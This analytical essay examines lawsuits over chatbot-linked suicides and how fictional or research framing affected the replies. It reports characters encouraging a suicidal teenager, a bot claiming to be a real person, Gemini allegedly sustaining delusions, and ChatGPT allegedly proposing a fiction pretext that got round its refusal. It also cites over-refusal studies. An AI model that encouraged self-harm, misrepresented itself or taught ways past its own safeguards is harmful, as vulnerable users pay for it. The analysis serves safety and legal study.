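Concern for a friend is different because, if the claim is true, somebody is in danger. A good answer would explain how to ask the friend directly about suicide, how to make their surroundings safer and when to call for emergency help. Much of that would also help a user who has invented the friend, so the assistant can give it without finding out whether the friend exists. A detailed answer to someone who claims to be a researcher, however, may be useful to a real researcher but dangerous to anybody else.

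Requests explained as a practical task are the hardest to handle, because an honest user needs operational detail. Someone who has lost their shed key needs a way to open the lock, and the same method would open a neighbour's. The assistant can sometimes help with the underlying problem instead, for example by suggesting a locksmith. When it can't, the request may look ordinary, and any sign of danger has to come from the rest of the conversation. Cedric Lacey's description of his son Amaurie's other messages is therefore very important, whether or not Amaurie gave a practical reason.

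Sincere practical requests can also end badly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) covers the death of Samuel Nelson, a college student whose family sued OpenAI in May 2026. The family says he followed the chatbot's advice about mixing substances, and that it "actively recommended" a combination on the day of his overdose. By their account, he wanted the advice so that he could follow it. That purpose justified accurate warnings about the danger, and doubting his honesty would not have made the advice safer.

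## Role-play as the setting of the whole conversation: the Character.AI suits

On Character.AI, a user picks a character and starts talking. Everything either side writes can be part of a scene from the first message, without the user having to claim to be writing a story. Adam Raine told ChatGPT he was building a character only after it resisted his question. The parents of Sewell Setzer III and Juliana Peralta instead describe children who confided in a character that was already there.

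### How the app supplies the fiction

In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia (2024), explains how the characters work. A character's creator fills in a name, a tagline, a short description, a greeting and a longer "definition", which often contains sample dialogue. The person chatting can add a persona describing who they are in the conversation. The creator writes the character's greeting, and the company's language model generates all its other lines.

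Garcia's side tested how closely characters follow their creators' instructions. One test character was told never to kiss anyone but did after a few exchanges. Another, which was never supposed to swear, supplied a list of swear words in one chat and was more reluctant in the next. These are only a few tests by one party to a lawsuit, but they suggest that safety rules written into a character's description are unreliable. For example, a character instructed to drop the role when a user mentions suicide might stay in it.

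### What Sewell told the characters

Sewell, who lived in Orlando, Florida, began using the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. Most of his conversations were with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. He used his own personas, including "Aegon" and "Daenero".

Writing as Daenero, Sewell told Dany that he hated himself, felt empty, and sometimes thought about killing himself. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist who reviewed chat logs and court papers in October 2024, quotes the exchange. The character's reply opened with stage directions about her narrowing eyes and hardening face. She asked why he would do such a thing, then told him not to talk like that and said, "I would die if I lost you." Sewell answered with a stage direction that he smiled, and suggested that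 they could die together.

So he disclosed his thoughts in role, at least on the surface, but the feelings were probably his own. His parents had arranged therapy for him in late 2023, and the therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. He also wrote in his journal about the relationship with Dany as part of his real life. According to his mother, he mentioned his real age in some chats, so the role-play already included facts about him.

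Garcia alleges a harsher reply in one conversation, in which the character kept returning to suicide after her son had raised it and asked whether he had a plan. He said he was considering something but did not know whether it would work. The character replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." Taken literally, this dismisses the one doubt he had expressed. Given the double negative, it could conceivably be a garbled attempt to discourage him, but a 14-year-old in crisis should not have had to work that out. Garcia also alleges that in another conversation, in 2023, a chatbot ignored his repeated statements that he wanted to die and turned the exchange sexual.

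Dany's "Don't talk like that" was an attempt to dissuade him, however theatrical. If the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) means the whole relationship when it writes that the character never de-escalated, its claim is too strong. The family claims more exactly, in GZERO Media's *Is AI responsible for a teen's suicide*, that the chatbot never broke character or gave him a crisis line. Dany objected to his death as a lover in a drama would, by saying what it would do to her. An adult who took his words seriously would have asked whether he was safe and who else was in the house.

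On the last night, Sewell told Dany that he would soon come home to her, and she asked him to come as soon as possible. When he asked what she would say if he could come right away, she replied, "Please do, my sweet king."

### What Juliana told Hero

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her main confidant was Hero, a chatbot based on a character from the video game *Omori*. The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) reports that, according to the lawsuit, she was an honor-roll student who felt isolated when she started confiding in Hero.

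Juliana's mother told CBS News that her daughter would write that she wanted to die, could not keep going and was crying herself to sleep. She said Hero gave Juliana "a pep talk", telling her not to speak that way and that he cared about her and would always be there. The mother was summarizing the messages rather than quoting log entries. She said they were "some variation of that" and presumed they came daily.

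If the summary is accurate, Juliana made these disclosures almost entirely out of role. She was describing her own nights, and in her mother's retelling Hero calls her by her real name, so no fictional plot obscured what she meant. Hero answered as a loyal friend because that was its role, and the role gave it no way to reach an adult.

Her mother compares it to telling a wall or a plant. It may have been worse in one respect, because a warm reply every night can make a child feel heard, while a child who tells a wall knows she still hasn't told anyone.

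### When a disclosure fits the plot

Sewell's case shows how a real disclosure can be mistaken for part of the story. Despair, devotion and threats of death are common in a *Game of Thrones* romance, and a language model continues the kind of text it has been given. Dany's reply fit the story, but it was addressed to a fictional lover called Daenero rather than to a boy in Orlando.

The same mechanism could explain why the character kept bringing up suicide. Garcia attributes this to programming meant to make the chatbot seem human. A simpler possibility is that suicide had become part of the story, and the model returned to it as it would have returned to a quarrel or a journey. Either way, an at-risk user's passing thought becomes a recurring subject of the conversation.

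A developer can object that many such scenes are only role-play. Garcia herself cites evidence that users role-play suicidal thoughts on the app. Noam Shazeer, one of the company's founders, said that someone training therapists would want "a bot that acts suicidal". If every dark line triggered a warning, people writing tragedies or practising difficult conversations would see many false alarms.

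Jerry Ruoti, then Character.AI's head of trust and safety, told Roose that the company's rules prohibited "the promotion or depiction of self-harm and suicide". A ban on depiction covers fiction, so under that rule the conversation was prohibited whether the despair was only Daenero's or also Sewell's, and the system did not have to determine which. Ruoti was describing the rules in October 2024, and they may have been different while Sewell was alive. The rule is also stricter than most novelists would accept. Still, a company with such a rule has a hard time arguing that it could not act because the words might have been fictional.

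Acting did not have to mean refusing, either. A message from outside the story, with a crisis line and a question about whether the user is safe, would delay a novelist by a few seconds. By October 2024, Character.AI had begun showing some users a pop-up of this kind when their messages contained certain keywords, but it was not active in February, when Sewell died. Even after the pop-up was introduced, Roose chatted about depression and self-harm on his own account without triggering it.

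The company had software that could interrupt a scene. In August 2024, a tester for Garcia's side who was posing as a 13-year-old saw a notice eight times in under an hour, each time because a character's sexual reply had broken the guidelines. The test took place six months after Sewell's death and after a reported change in the filter settings, so it doesn't establish what was possible in February. It does show that software can check what a character writes during role-play.

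### When figurative language carries a plan

A keyword filter would have found nothing in the final exchange as Roose quotes it, because the meaning depended on the earlier conversation. Anyone might write "come home" to a partner, and Dany's answer, read on its own, is affectionate.

Sewell had already told the same character that he thought about killing himself to be free from the world, and had linked dying with being together. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* adds that the chatbot repeatedly steered their talk back to suicide and to "shifting", an online term for moving one's consciousness into another reality, often a fictional one. Juliana reportedly wrote about shifting in her notebook too. Anyone who read Sewell's chats from the start would have had reason to ask what "home" meant.

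It is less clear whether the model could have connected his messages on the last night to his earlier disclosures. As with Adam Raine's March messages, those disclosures may not have been in the text the model received. If they were not, another part of the system would have needed to keep a record that this user had talked about suicide and use it to interpret his later messages.

Garcia's lawyers also report a test from June 2024, in which a tester who had identified as a 13-year-old told a character, "I don't want to be here anymore." The character replied that something bad might happen and that it was too dangerous, then invited the tester to "come to my reality". Garcia argues that the character recognised the danger. But hesitation before a forbidden step is also a stock device in romantic fiction, so the reply proves little about whether it did. The test does show that the same double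 meaning could recur with a different user months after Sewell's death.

In *Raine*, Adam had stated his plan openly, and ChatGPT introduced the figurative language. Sewell's last quoted messages contain no such plain statement, though there may be one in messages the public has not seen. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that her son made other "heartbreaking statements" in the minutes before he died. Her lawyers have reviewed them, but she said she had not been allowed to because the company claimed them as trade secrets. If he said outright what he was about to do, figurative language was not the problem that night.

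### What a fiction notice can and cannot do

Above Sewell's chats, the app displayed the notice "everything Characters say is made up!" Garcia calls it small, hard to see and contradicted by the characters themselves. In one of her side's tests, a self-described 13-year-old asked a character named "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor. It replied, "Hello, yes I am a real person, I'm not a bot." The notice technically applies to that answer too, but few 13-year-olds will make that inference when a sympathetic character has just told them the opposite.

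A notice can correct users who mistake a chatbot for a person, as some did. Garcia reproduces app-store reviews from users who she says made this mistake. A notice can also warn users against relying on a character's advice or credentials. That mattered on an app where one character that called itself a "licensed CBT therapist" had taken part in at least 27.4 million chats.

It is much less clear that Sewell was making that mistake. His mother alleges that he lacked the maturity to understand that Dany was not real. Roose writes that Sewell knew she was a language model, with no human typing, and became attached anyway. Sewell's journal partly supports both accounts. He wrote that he liked his room because he could "detach from this 'reality'" there and feel closer to Dany, which suggests that he could tell the two worlds apart and preferred hers. In another entry, he wrote that he and the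 character both became depressed when they were separated, so he seems to have believed that she had feelings.

If Roose is right, a larger notice would not have changed much. Sewell's despair was real even though he knew Dany was made up. People cry at films they know are fictional, and a character who replies to them by name late at night affects them more strongly.

The notice also covered only what the characters said, while the danger in both suits lay in the children's messages. Character.AI told Roose that it would soon adopt a longer version, describing the chatbot as "not a real person" and warning users not to rely on its words "as fact or advice". That version makes it clearer that the user is not talking to a person, but it still doesn't help a user who has just said he wants to die. A permanent label saying that everything is fiction could even encourage a lonely teenager to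 feel that what he types doesn't count as telling anyone.

### Jonathan Gavalas and a story taken for fact

The suit over Jonathan Gavalas's death involves an adult user and a general-purpose assistant, Google's Gemini. Gavalas, 36, died by suicide on 2 October 2025 after long conversations with Gemini. His father alleges that it convinced his son that he was on a covert mission to free his sentient AI wife while federal agents pursued him. He also alleges that the conversations led Gavalas to attempt a mass-casualty attack near Miami International Airport, believing he was fighting a secret war.

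Much of this could be the plot of a thriller, and a model might well continue it as one. Sewell had chosen a role-play app and a character from television, but Gavalas, according to his father, did not think he was in a story. A notice that the conversation was fiction would at least have addressed the mistake he is said to have made, though a man who believes that agents are watching him might take the notice as part of the cover-up.

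Whether he ever asked Gemini if they were role-playing, and what it answered, therefore matters more than any banner. A user who asks that question has started to doubt the story, which gives the chatbot a chance to get him out of it. If Gemini told him plainly that it was fiction and he carried on, Google would have a point in its favour. If it told him the mission was real, it would have removed the doubt that might have protected him. "Mental Health Helper" shows how easily a model can give the wrong answer by staying in character. A chatbot can play a spy or a queen for as long as the user likes, but it should step out of the role to answer a sincere question about whether any of it is real.

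### Character.AI's position and the missing pretext

Character.AI called Sewell's death tragic and told Roose that it took safety "very seriously". After reviewing Sewell's account, the company also said that some of Dany's more sexual and graphic replies had been edited, presumably by him. The app lets users replace a character's reply with their own text, which it then labels "edited". Garcia acknowledges the labels but says she cannot tell whether the original replies were milder or worse. According to Roose, most of the messages Sewell received had no such label.

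In court the company argued that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, bars this suit as it has barred similar claims over other media, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organisation FIRE. The judge declined to dismiss the suit on that ground in May 2025. The comparison with other media is reasonable for Dany's lines, which are dialogue for a fictional queen. It fits the rest of the exchange less well, because a novel cannot receive a reader's confession and so the question of how it should respond has never come up.

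In its public defence, Character.AI did not claim that Sewell used fiction to trick it. Garcia's original complaint does not describe him getting something a character had refused by calling the request a story, and the public accounts of Juliana's conversations don't describe her doing so either. The closest thing to such a trick is the edit function, which lets a user steer the fiction by rewriting a reply. Because the model continues from the existing text, one altered line could influence the lines that follow. But Character.AI raised the edits in connection with sexual messages, not the ones about suicide.

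That absence does not show that the app resisted pretexts well. Users need a pretext only to get past a refusal, and the characters in these two suits seldom seem to have refused to keep talking.

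## Misuse or foreseeable use: who answers for a framed request

In its *Raine* answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI claims that Adam Raine intentionally worked around ChatGPT's safety filters and repeatedly disguised his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Character.AI never made that accusation against Sewell Setzer. On OpenAI's view, a user who gives a false reason for a request bears at least part of the responsibility for what follows. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that Adam was "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reported.

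### OpenAI's argument

The answer was not on the court's website when the first reports appeared, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* points out, so most readers know it from passages that NBC News and Bloomberg quoted. Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death* lists the rules OpenAI says he broke, and *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* quotes the one about safeguards. The argument runs roughly like this:

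1. Users under 18 need consent from a parent or guardian.
2. Nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.
3. Users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations".
4. Adam broke all of these rules.
5. If anything can be called the cause of his death, his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused it or contributed to it.

The words "or contributed to it" give OpenAI a fallback. The company owes nothing if his misuse was the whole cause, and less if it was part of the cause. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*, an automated summary, lists lack of causation and comparative fault among the defences, along with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

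### The parents' reply to each rule

The parental-consent rule probably helps OpenAI least, because it is hard to connect with the harm. If Adam's parents had agreed to his using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, it would presumably have given him the same replies the following March. OpenAI could argue that parents who are asked for consent supervise more closely, but it announced parental controls only after the family sued. Teenage use was also foreseeable. The plaintiffs' memorandum in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026) cites a Pew Research finding that the number of teenagers using ChatGPT for schoolwork had doubled since 2023.

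The terms may not bind a minor. Section 6710 of California's Family Code lets minors disaffirm, or cancel, most contracts before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies in that period, the heirs or a personal representative can do it, so Adam's parents could try to cancel the terms on his behalf. Some federal courts have refused to let minors reject a social network's terms while they keep using it, but that reasoning is harder to apply to someone who has died.

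Even if the contract were cancelled, OpenAI could still argue that it had warned Adam in its terms which uses were unsafe. A jury would then have to consider whether a 16-year-old was likely to read and understand the warning, and whether it would have changed what he did.

TechSpot describes the rule against self-harm use as a ban on asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm or suicide. Taken literally, that would make a plea for help a breach, although OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to such pleas with crisis resources and to keep talking. A ban on using ChatGPT to plan or carry out self-harm would make more sense. But at-risk users are the people most likely to break even this narrower rule, and a sentence in the terms of use is unlikely to stop them. OpenAI built safeguards for these users, so it must have expected some of them to break the rule.

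Adam's parents argue that the workaround prohibited by OpenAI's safeguards rule was foreseeable and that ChatGPT itself suggested it. The rule shows that OpenAI expected people to try to get past its safeguards, but if that were enough to settle the matter, any company that wrote a sensible prohibition would be conceding its case. The alleged suggestion is stronger evidence. According to the parents, ChatGPT named writing as an acceptable reason just before Adam claimed to be building a character, which would make it difficult to call that use unforeseeable.

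If the full transcripts show that he was already using pretexts before ChatGPT made that offer, the workaround would still be foreseeable, but the parents could no longer say that he learned it from ChatGPT. The public may eventually be able to check this. In a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion of the transcripts under seal and that the company would follow the court's decision.

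### Misuse and shared fault in California law

Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable". People stand on dining chairs to change light bulbs, and a chair maker has to expect that even if the chair has a label warning against it. Likewise, a prohibition in OpenAI's terms doesn't make it unforeseeable that some users will ignore it.

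Even if the misuse was foreseeable, the parents must still prove that the design was defective. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, they can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, they can show that its design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

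The second test seems better suited to a framing-based exception because the exception has benefits. A jury would weigh what novelists and researchers gain from detailed answers about suicide against the danger to at-risk users. It would also consider whether a safer design was feasible, such as a chatbot that helps with a scene but leaves out operational detail whatever the user's reason. Proof that one user lied would not be enough, because OpenAI would have to defend the exception itself.

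Comparative fault reduces the damages instead of defeating the claim. Before 1975, an injured person's own carelessness could defeat a negligence claim in California. The state's Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Li v. Yellow Cab* and extended the new approach to strict product liability three years later, in *Daly v. General Motors*. If a jury valued the Raine family's losses at $10 million and assigned 30% of the fault to Adam and 70% to OpenAI, the family would receive $7 million. A jury can also assign fault to other people, which may be part of what Edelson meant when he complained that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

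A jury compares a minor's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person of the same age, intelligence, knowledge and experience, which would probably keep Adam's share of the fault down. Jurors may also be reluctant to blame a suicidal boy for behaviour that comes with the crisis the safeguard was meant to handle. An adult in a calmer state who lied persistently to get the same information could expect less sympathy.

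Suicide also creates a separate problem of causation. In older negligence cases such as *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), California courts treated a suicide as the person's own independent act, which ended the defendant's responsibility unless the defendant's negligence had caused a mental condition in which the person could not resist the impulse. OpenAI's emphasis on Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts fits that argument well, because it is harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his condition if he was already in danger before he used it. The parents' design claims don't depend only on proving that, since the parents also allege that ChatGPT supplied information he used.

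Misuse is an awkward defense to another claim, made in the suits over Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. All four suits rely on the statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the Shamblin suit also invokes the manslaughter statute. A law against aiding suicide assumes that the person being helped intends to die, so it would make little sense to excuse the helper because that person had broken a rule against seeking such help. The families would have difficulty, however, because they would have to show that a company, or its software, acted deliberately.

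### Whether a false purpose is a bypass

OpenAI can argue that Adam's claim to be building a character was like a fake ID. A teenager who shows one at a bar has bypassed the age check, even though the bar serves adults with real ones. Likewise, an exception for fiction is meant for people writing fiction.

The comparison fails because a bar can check a customer's age, which decides whether it may serve them, while ChatGPT had no way to check whether Adam was writing a story. If the parents' excerpts are representative, a real novelist who typed the same words would have received much the same answer. A closer comparison is a bartender who never asks for ID and tells a boy that he could serve him if he were 21. If the boy then claims to be 21, he has still lied, but the bar would struggle to describe the exchange as a safeguard.

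Responsibility depends largely on what OpenAI's rules allowed at the time. If they allowed operational detail for fictional purposes, ChatGPT followed them based on what Adam had told it, and the only thing he did wrong was to lie. If they allowed stories to depict suicide but not to include usable instructions, ChatGPT broke them whether or not he was writing a story, and believing him would not have justified the reply.

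"Bypass" could also mean something more technical, such as using hidden commands or software to disable a filter. OpenAI could have written that users must not give false reasons for a request, but the clause quoted in the press doesn't include that rule. Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, if other rules of interpretation can't settle an ambiguity, courts resolve it against the party that caused it, usually the one that wrote the contract.

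OpenAI can fairly answer one part of the parents' case by pointing out that a chatbot has no authority to change the company's terms. ChatGPT's offer to help with writing was therefore not OpenAI's permission to falsely claim that a request was for writing. That may be enough under contract law, but in a product liability claim the offer is part of how the product behaved. The parents can present it as a defect without showing that anyone at OpenAI approved it.

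The safeguards rule also applies only to exchanges in which Adam gave a false purpose, and his parents quote just one such exchange. For the rest, OpenAI would have to rely on the rule against self-harm use or show from the full transcripts that he used other pretexts.

### Deceiving a system that already had warnings

Someone who sues for fraud in California generally has to show that they reasonably relied on the false statement. Although OpenAI isn't suing Adam for fraud, asking whether it was reasonable to rely on what he said is a useful test of its defence. Adam had described his own suicidal thoughts 11 days before he claimed to be writing a story, which made the claim less believable than it would have been from a stranger.

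Those earlier statements hurt OpenAI most if they were in the text the model was working from, because his intent to deceive would then explain very little about the model's response. If a classifier alone flagged his messages at the time, the model may have been misled even though the company had the information it needed to step in.

The warnings also matter more to some claims than to others. The strict liability claims don't require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew about Adam. On negligence, a jury must ask what a careful company would have known and done, so a series of ignored flags could be very damaging. Intent to deceive is most relevant to comparative fault, where a jury could assign Adam some fault for lying and still assign OpenAI more for disregarding what he had already said.

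Another reason not to give the deception too much weight is that people in a suicidal crisis often hide it, particularly when they think admitting it will make someone intervene. A safeguard that protects only users who say they are in danger therefore misses many of the people it was built for. A novelist might also answer "No" to a question about his safety, so a denial proves little by itself. OpenAI's defence would be much stronger against an adult who had shown no sign of distress and had invented a convincing novel without any prompting from ChatGPT.

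### The reliance clause and Section 230

OpenAI also cites a liability provision under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information", according to TechSpot. It says its FAQ page warns users to verify what ChatGPT tells them. These warnings are useful when a chatbot gets something wrong, but the Raines' complaint is that ChatGPT gave their son information that was accurate enough to use, and confirming it elsewhere would not have made him safer.

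A seller in California also cannot use a contract to escape strict liability when a defective product injures a consumer. The reliance clause would matter more if the courts decided that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

Under Section 230, an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protects a forum from most claims over what its members post. The obvious objection to applying it to ChatGPT is that OpenAI's system generates the replies. OpenAI could respond that a reply is built from the user's prompt and from text that other people wrote. In a framed request, the user does supply the premise of the story, as Adam did with the idea of a character, but his parents are suing over the materials and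 steps that ChatGPT allegedly supplied.

The National Law Review's commentary calls it "highly unlikely" that a Section 230 defence will succeed. The closest California decision, described in Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026), concerns social media. On 9 June 2026, a state trial judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect, because a chatbot's design is harder to separate from its content when the alleged harm came through the words it generated.

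### What the courts have decided

Courts had made only preliminary rulings in the chatbot death cases by late 2026. The table covers the main ones. The *Lyons* suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions.

| Ruling | What the court decided | What it did not reach |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, May 2025 (federal court, Florida) | The design-defect and failure-to-warn claims could proceed, and the First Amendment did not block them at that stage | Whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death |
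| Coordination order, 3 February 2026 (San Francisco Superior Court) | Twelve suits against OpenAI would go before one judge | Misuse, comparative fault, Section 230 and every other defence |
| *Lyons*, 13 April 2026 (federal court, California) | The suit over Soelberg's death could continue alongside a state suit over his mother's | Whether ChatGPT contributed to either death |

Lawyers describe the *Garcia* ruling in conflicting ways. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left open whether the chatbot was a product, while The National Law Review says the court found that it was one. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* helps explain the disagreement. The judge allowed claims about design features, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, and separated them from claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations.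 So she treated the app as a product only for the design claims, and at an early stage of the case.

She also ruled narrowly on speech. She accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. A final ruling could have gone either way.

It isn't obvious how the distinction between features and expression would apply to a framed request. An answer written "for a character" looks like expression, but a model's tendency to accept an unverified purpose looks more like a design feature, which is how the Raines would want a court to see it. Garcia's complaint describes no such pretext, so the Florida judge had no reason to decide the question. The settlement ended the case before any court reached the merits, and it sets no precedent for the suits against OpenAI.

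The *Lyons* ruling is even narrower. OpenAI argued that the federal suit should be halted because relatives were already suing in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that ChatGPT's role in a killing and its role in a suicide are not necessarily the same question.

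The misuse defence is most likely to be tested in the coordinated California cases. In their memorandum, the plaintiffs predict that OpenAI will raise the same defences in all eight original suits, although the argument about safeguards has an obvious factual basis only in *Raine*. Judge Murphy ordered both sides to keep negotiating over evidence they had already requested, even while the cases were paused. The judge also sent any appeals to California's First Appellate District, whose published decisions bind trial courts statewide. Press coverage up to late 2026 mentions neither a trial date nor a ruling on whether Adam Raine's claim to be building a character was misuse.

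## When a stated purpose should change the answer

If *Raine* goes to trial, a jury may have to decide whether a framing-based exception does more good than harm. Someone defending the exception could argue:

- Fiction and research about suicide are valuable.
- Most people who say they are writing a story or doing research are telling the truth.
- Refusing them costs them something.
- A chatbot can't check who is telling the truth.
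- It should therefore believe the stated purpose and answer in full.

All four premises are at least partly true, but they support much less than a full answer.

### Testing the premises

According to *Preventing suicide* (2023), a World Health Organization guide for media professionals, widely publicised stories of death by suicide are often followed by more suicides, while stories of people overcoming a crisis can lead to fewer. The guide is about media reports, and most drafts written with a chatbot never reach the public. Still, an assistant that refused all writing about suicide would also turn away people writing about survival.

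The value of research is easier to show. In *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus*, Park, Baik and colleagues (2026) built a collection of expert-labelled texts for training software to detect harmful suicide content. Building such software requires working with the material it is meant to detect.

Most people who mention a story or a study are probably sincere. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a user interviewed about chatbot refusals said that most people "aren't trying to prompt engineer it" and just want help. But someone who really is writing a story may also be in danger. The exception is justified only if most of the people who give these reasons are safe as well as sincere, and the harm to the rest is small enough to accept.

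In its safety tests, Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, groups messages about suicide into clearly concerning, benign and ambiguous. It counts suicide prevention research as benign, but it puts fiction and research in general in the ambiguous group, along with indirect expressions of distress.

The evidence that refusals hinder users is strongest for older or smaller models. *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models moralised at emerging writers or refused to help them with dark themes. A comedian in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) could not get dark jokes from a model because, he said, "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". Other participants objected that the model was editing their work before they could judge it themselves.

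A stated research purpose does not always help, either. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models from 2024 to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. Their instructions told the models to act as an anthropologist analysing the interviews. The models refused 44% of requests on average, most often because of the violence the men described, and left up to 65% of some men's accounts unanalysed. The researchers call this "narrative erasure".

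More recent models refuse far less. In *Protecting the Wellbeing of Our Users* (2025), Anthropic reported that its latest models at the time refused between 0% and 0.075% of benign requests related to suicide. However, Anthropic was testing its own products on artificial messages, and ambiguous requests, which would include those of most novelists, are a harder test. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but that its replies in some harm-reduction conversations were longer and more detailed than the company wanted.

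Some writers would lose nothing from a refusal. The queer and disabled fiction writers in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024), a preliminary study, agreed almost unanimously that nobody should use generative AI to write fiction. Pederson, a humanities professor at Boston University, argues in *Sam Altman's terrible reason for letting ChatGPT talk to teens about suicide* that anyone whose first impulse is to ask ChatGPT about suicide probably shouldn't be writing a book about it. His complaint is about how people write, and it doesn't show that refusing them is harmless, since a first-time novelist without an editor or medical contacts may have few other people to ask.

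A developer can check a chatbot's reply, even though the chatbot cannot check whether a user is writing a novel. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method that OpenAI built on this idea for GPT-5. The researchers asked an older model, o3, for the same hazardous technical information in two differently worded messages, and it answered the neutral one in full but refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

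Under the newer method, a grading model gives each reply a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h × s*. A dangerous reply therefore gets no reward, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful. The model being trained gets the most reward by giving whatever part of the answer is safe or by suggesting a useful alternative.

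In a controlled comparison on requests related to wrongdoing, human reviewers rated 90% of the new method's replies safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the new method's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%. These results suggest that a developer can protect users without deciding whether each user's stated purpose is true. The experiments did not cover self-harm, so they don't show that the method works equally well there.

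### How much a disclosure changes the odds

An example with invented figures can show what an assistant can learn about risk from a stated purpose. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for detail about suicide for a story, and 100 of them are at risk. Suppose 60% of the at-risk users and 1% of the others had earlier told the chatbot that they were having suicidal thoughts.

| Group | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
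|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Disclosed suicidal thoughts earlier | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| Disclosed nothing | 40 | 9,801 | 0.4% |

The disclosure raises the chance that a user is at risk from 1% to about 38%. The starting odds are 1 to 99. At-risk users are 60 times as likely as others to have made a disclosure, so the odds become 60 to 99, which is a chance of 60 out of 159.

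A stated purpose doesn't change the estimated risk if at-risk users and others give it equally often. Suppose the 10,000 came from a larger group of 20,000 users who asked for the same detail, 200 of them at risk. If half the at-risk users and half the others said it was for a story, the 10,000 would include 100 at-risk users, which is still 1%. The same is true after a disclosure, so a user who has described suicidal thoughts and then mentions a story still has a 38% chance of being at risk.

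People in crisis and other users may not mention stories equally often. If people in crisis learn from refusals which reason works, 80% of them might mention a story, compared with only 40% of other users. The share at risk among people who mention a story would then be about 2%, making it a weak warning sign. If people in crisis rarely bothered with a pretext, mentioning a story would be weakly reassuring. A developer would have to measure how often each group does this, rather than assume that a plausible reason means a user is at lower risk.

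A user's denial of danger is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the assistant asks all 159 people who made a disclosure whether they are in danger, and all 99 who are safe say no, but so do 54 of the 60 who are at risk. Among those who said no, 35% are at risk (54 of 153), compared with 38% of the whole group. If ChatGPT had access to their earlier disclosures, Adam Raine's "No" and Luca Walker's reported denial should barely have changed its estimate of the risk.

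The 38% depends heavily on how rarely safe users disclose suicidal thoughts. Some people write about suicide because they have been suicidal themselves, so a disclosure rate of 1% could be too low. At 5%, 495 safe users would disclose, and the share of disclosing users who are at risk would fall to about 11%. That is still much higher than the 1% among all users, but a system that treated everyone who disclosed as in danger would be wrong in about eight of nine cases.

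The assistant's decision should also depend on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *p* be the chance that the user is at risk, *H* the expected harm of answering a user who is at risk, and *c* the harm of withholding the answer from a user who is safe. Withholding is better when *p × H* is greater than *(1 − p) × c*. This means *H* has to be more than 99 times *c* when the risk is 1%, but only about 1.65 times *c* when the risk is 38%.

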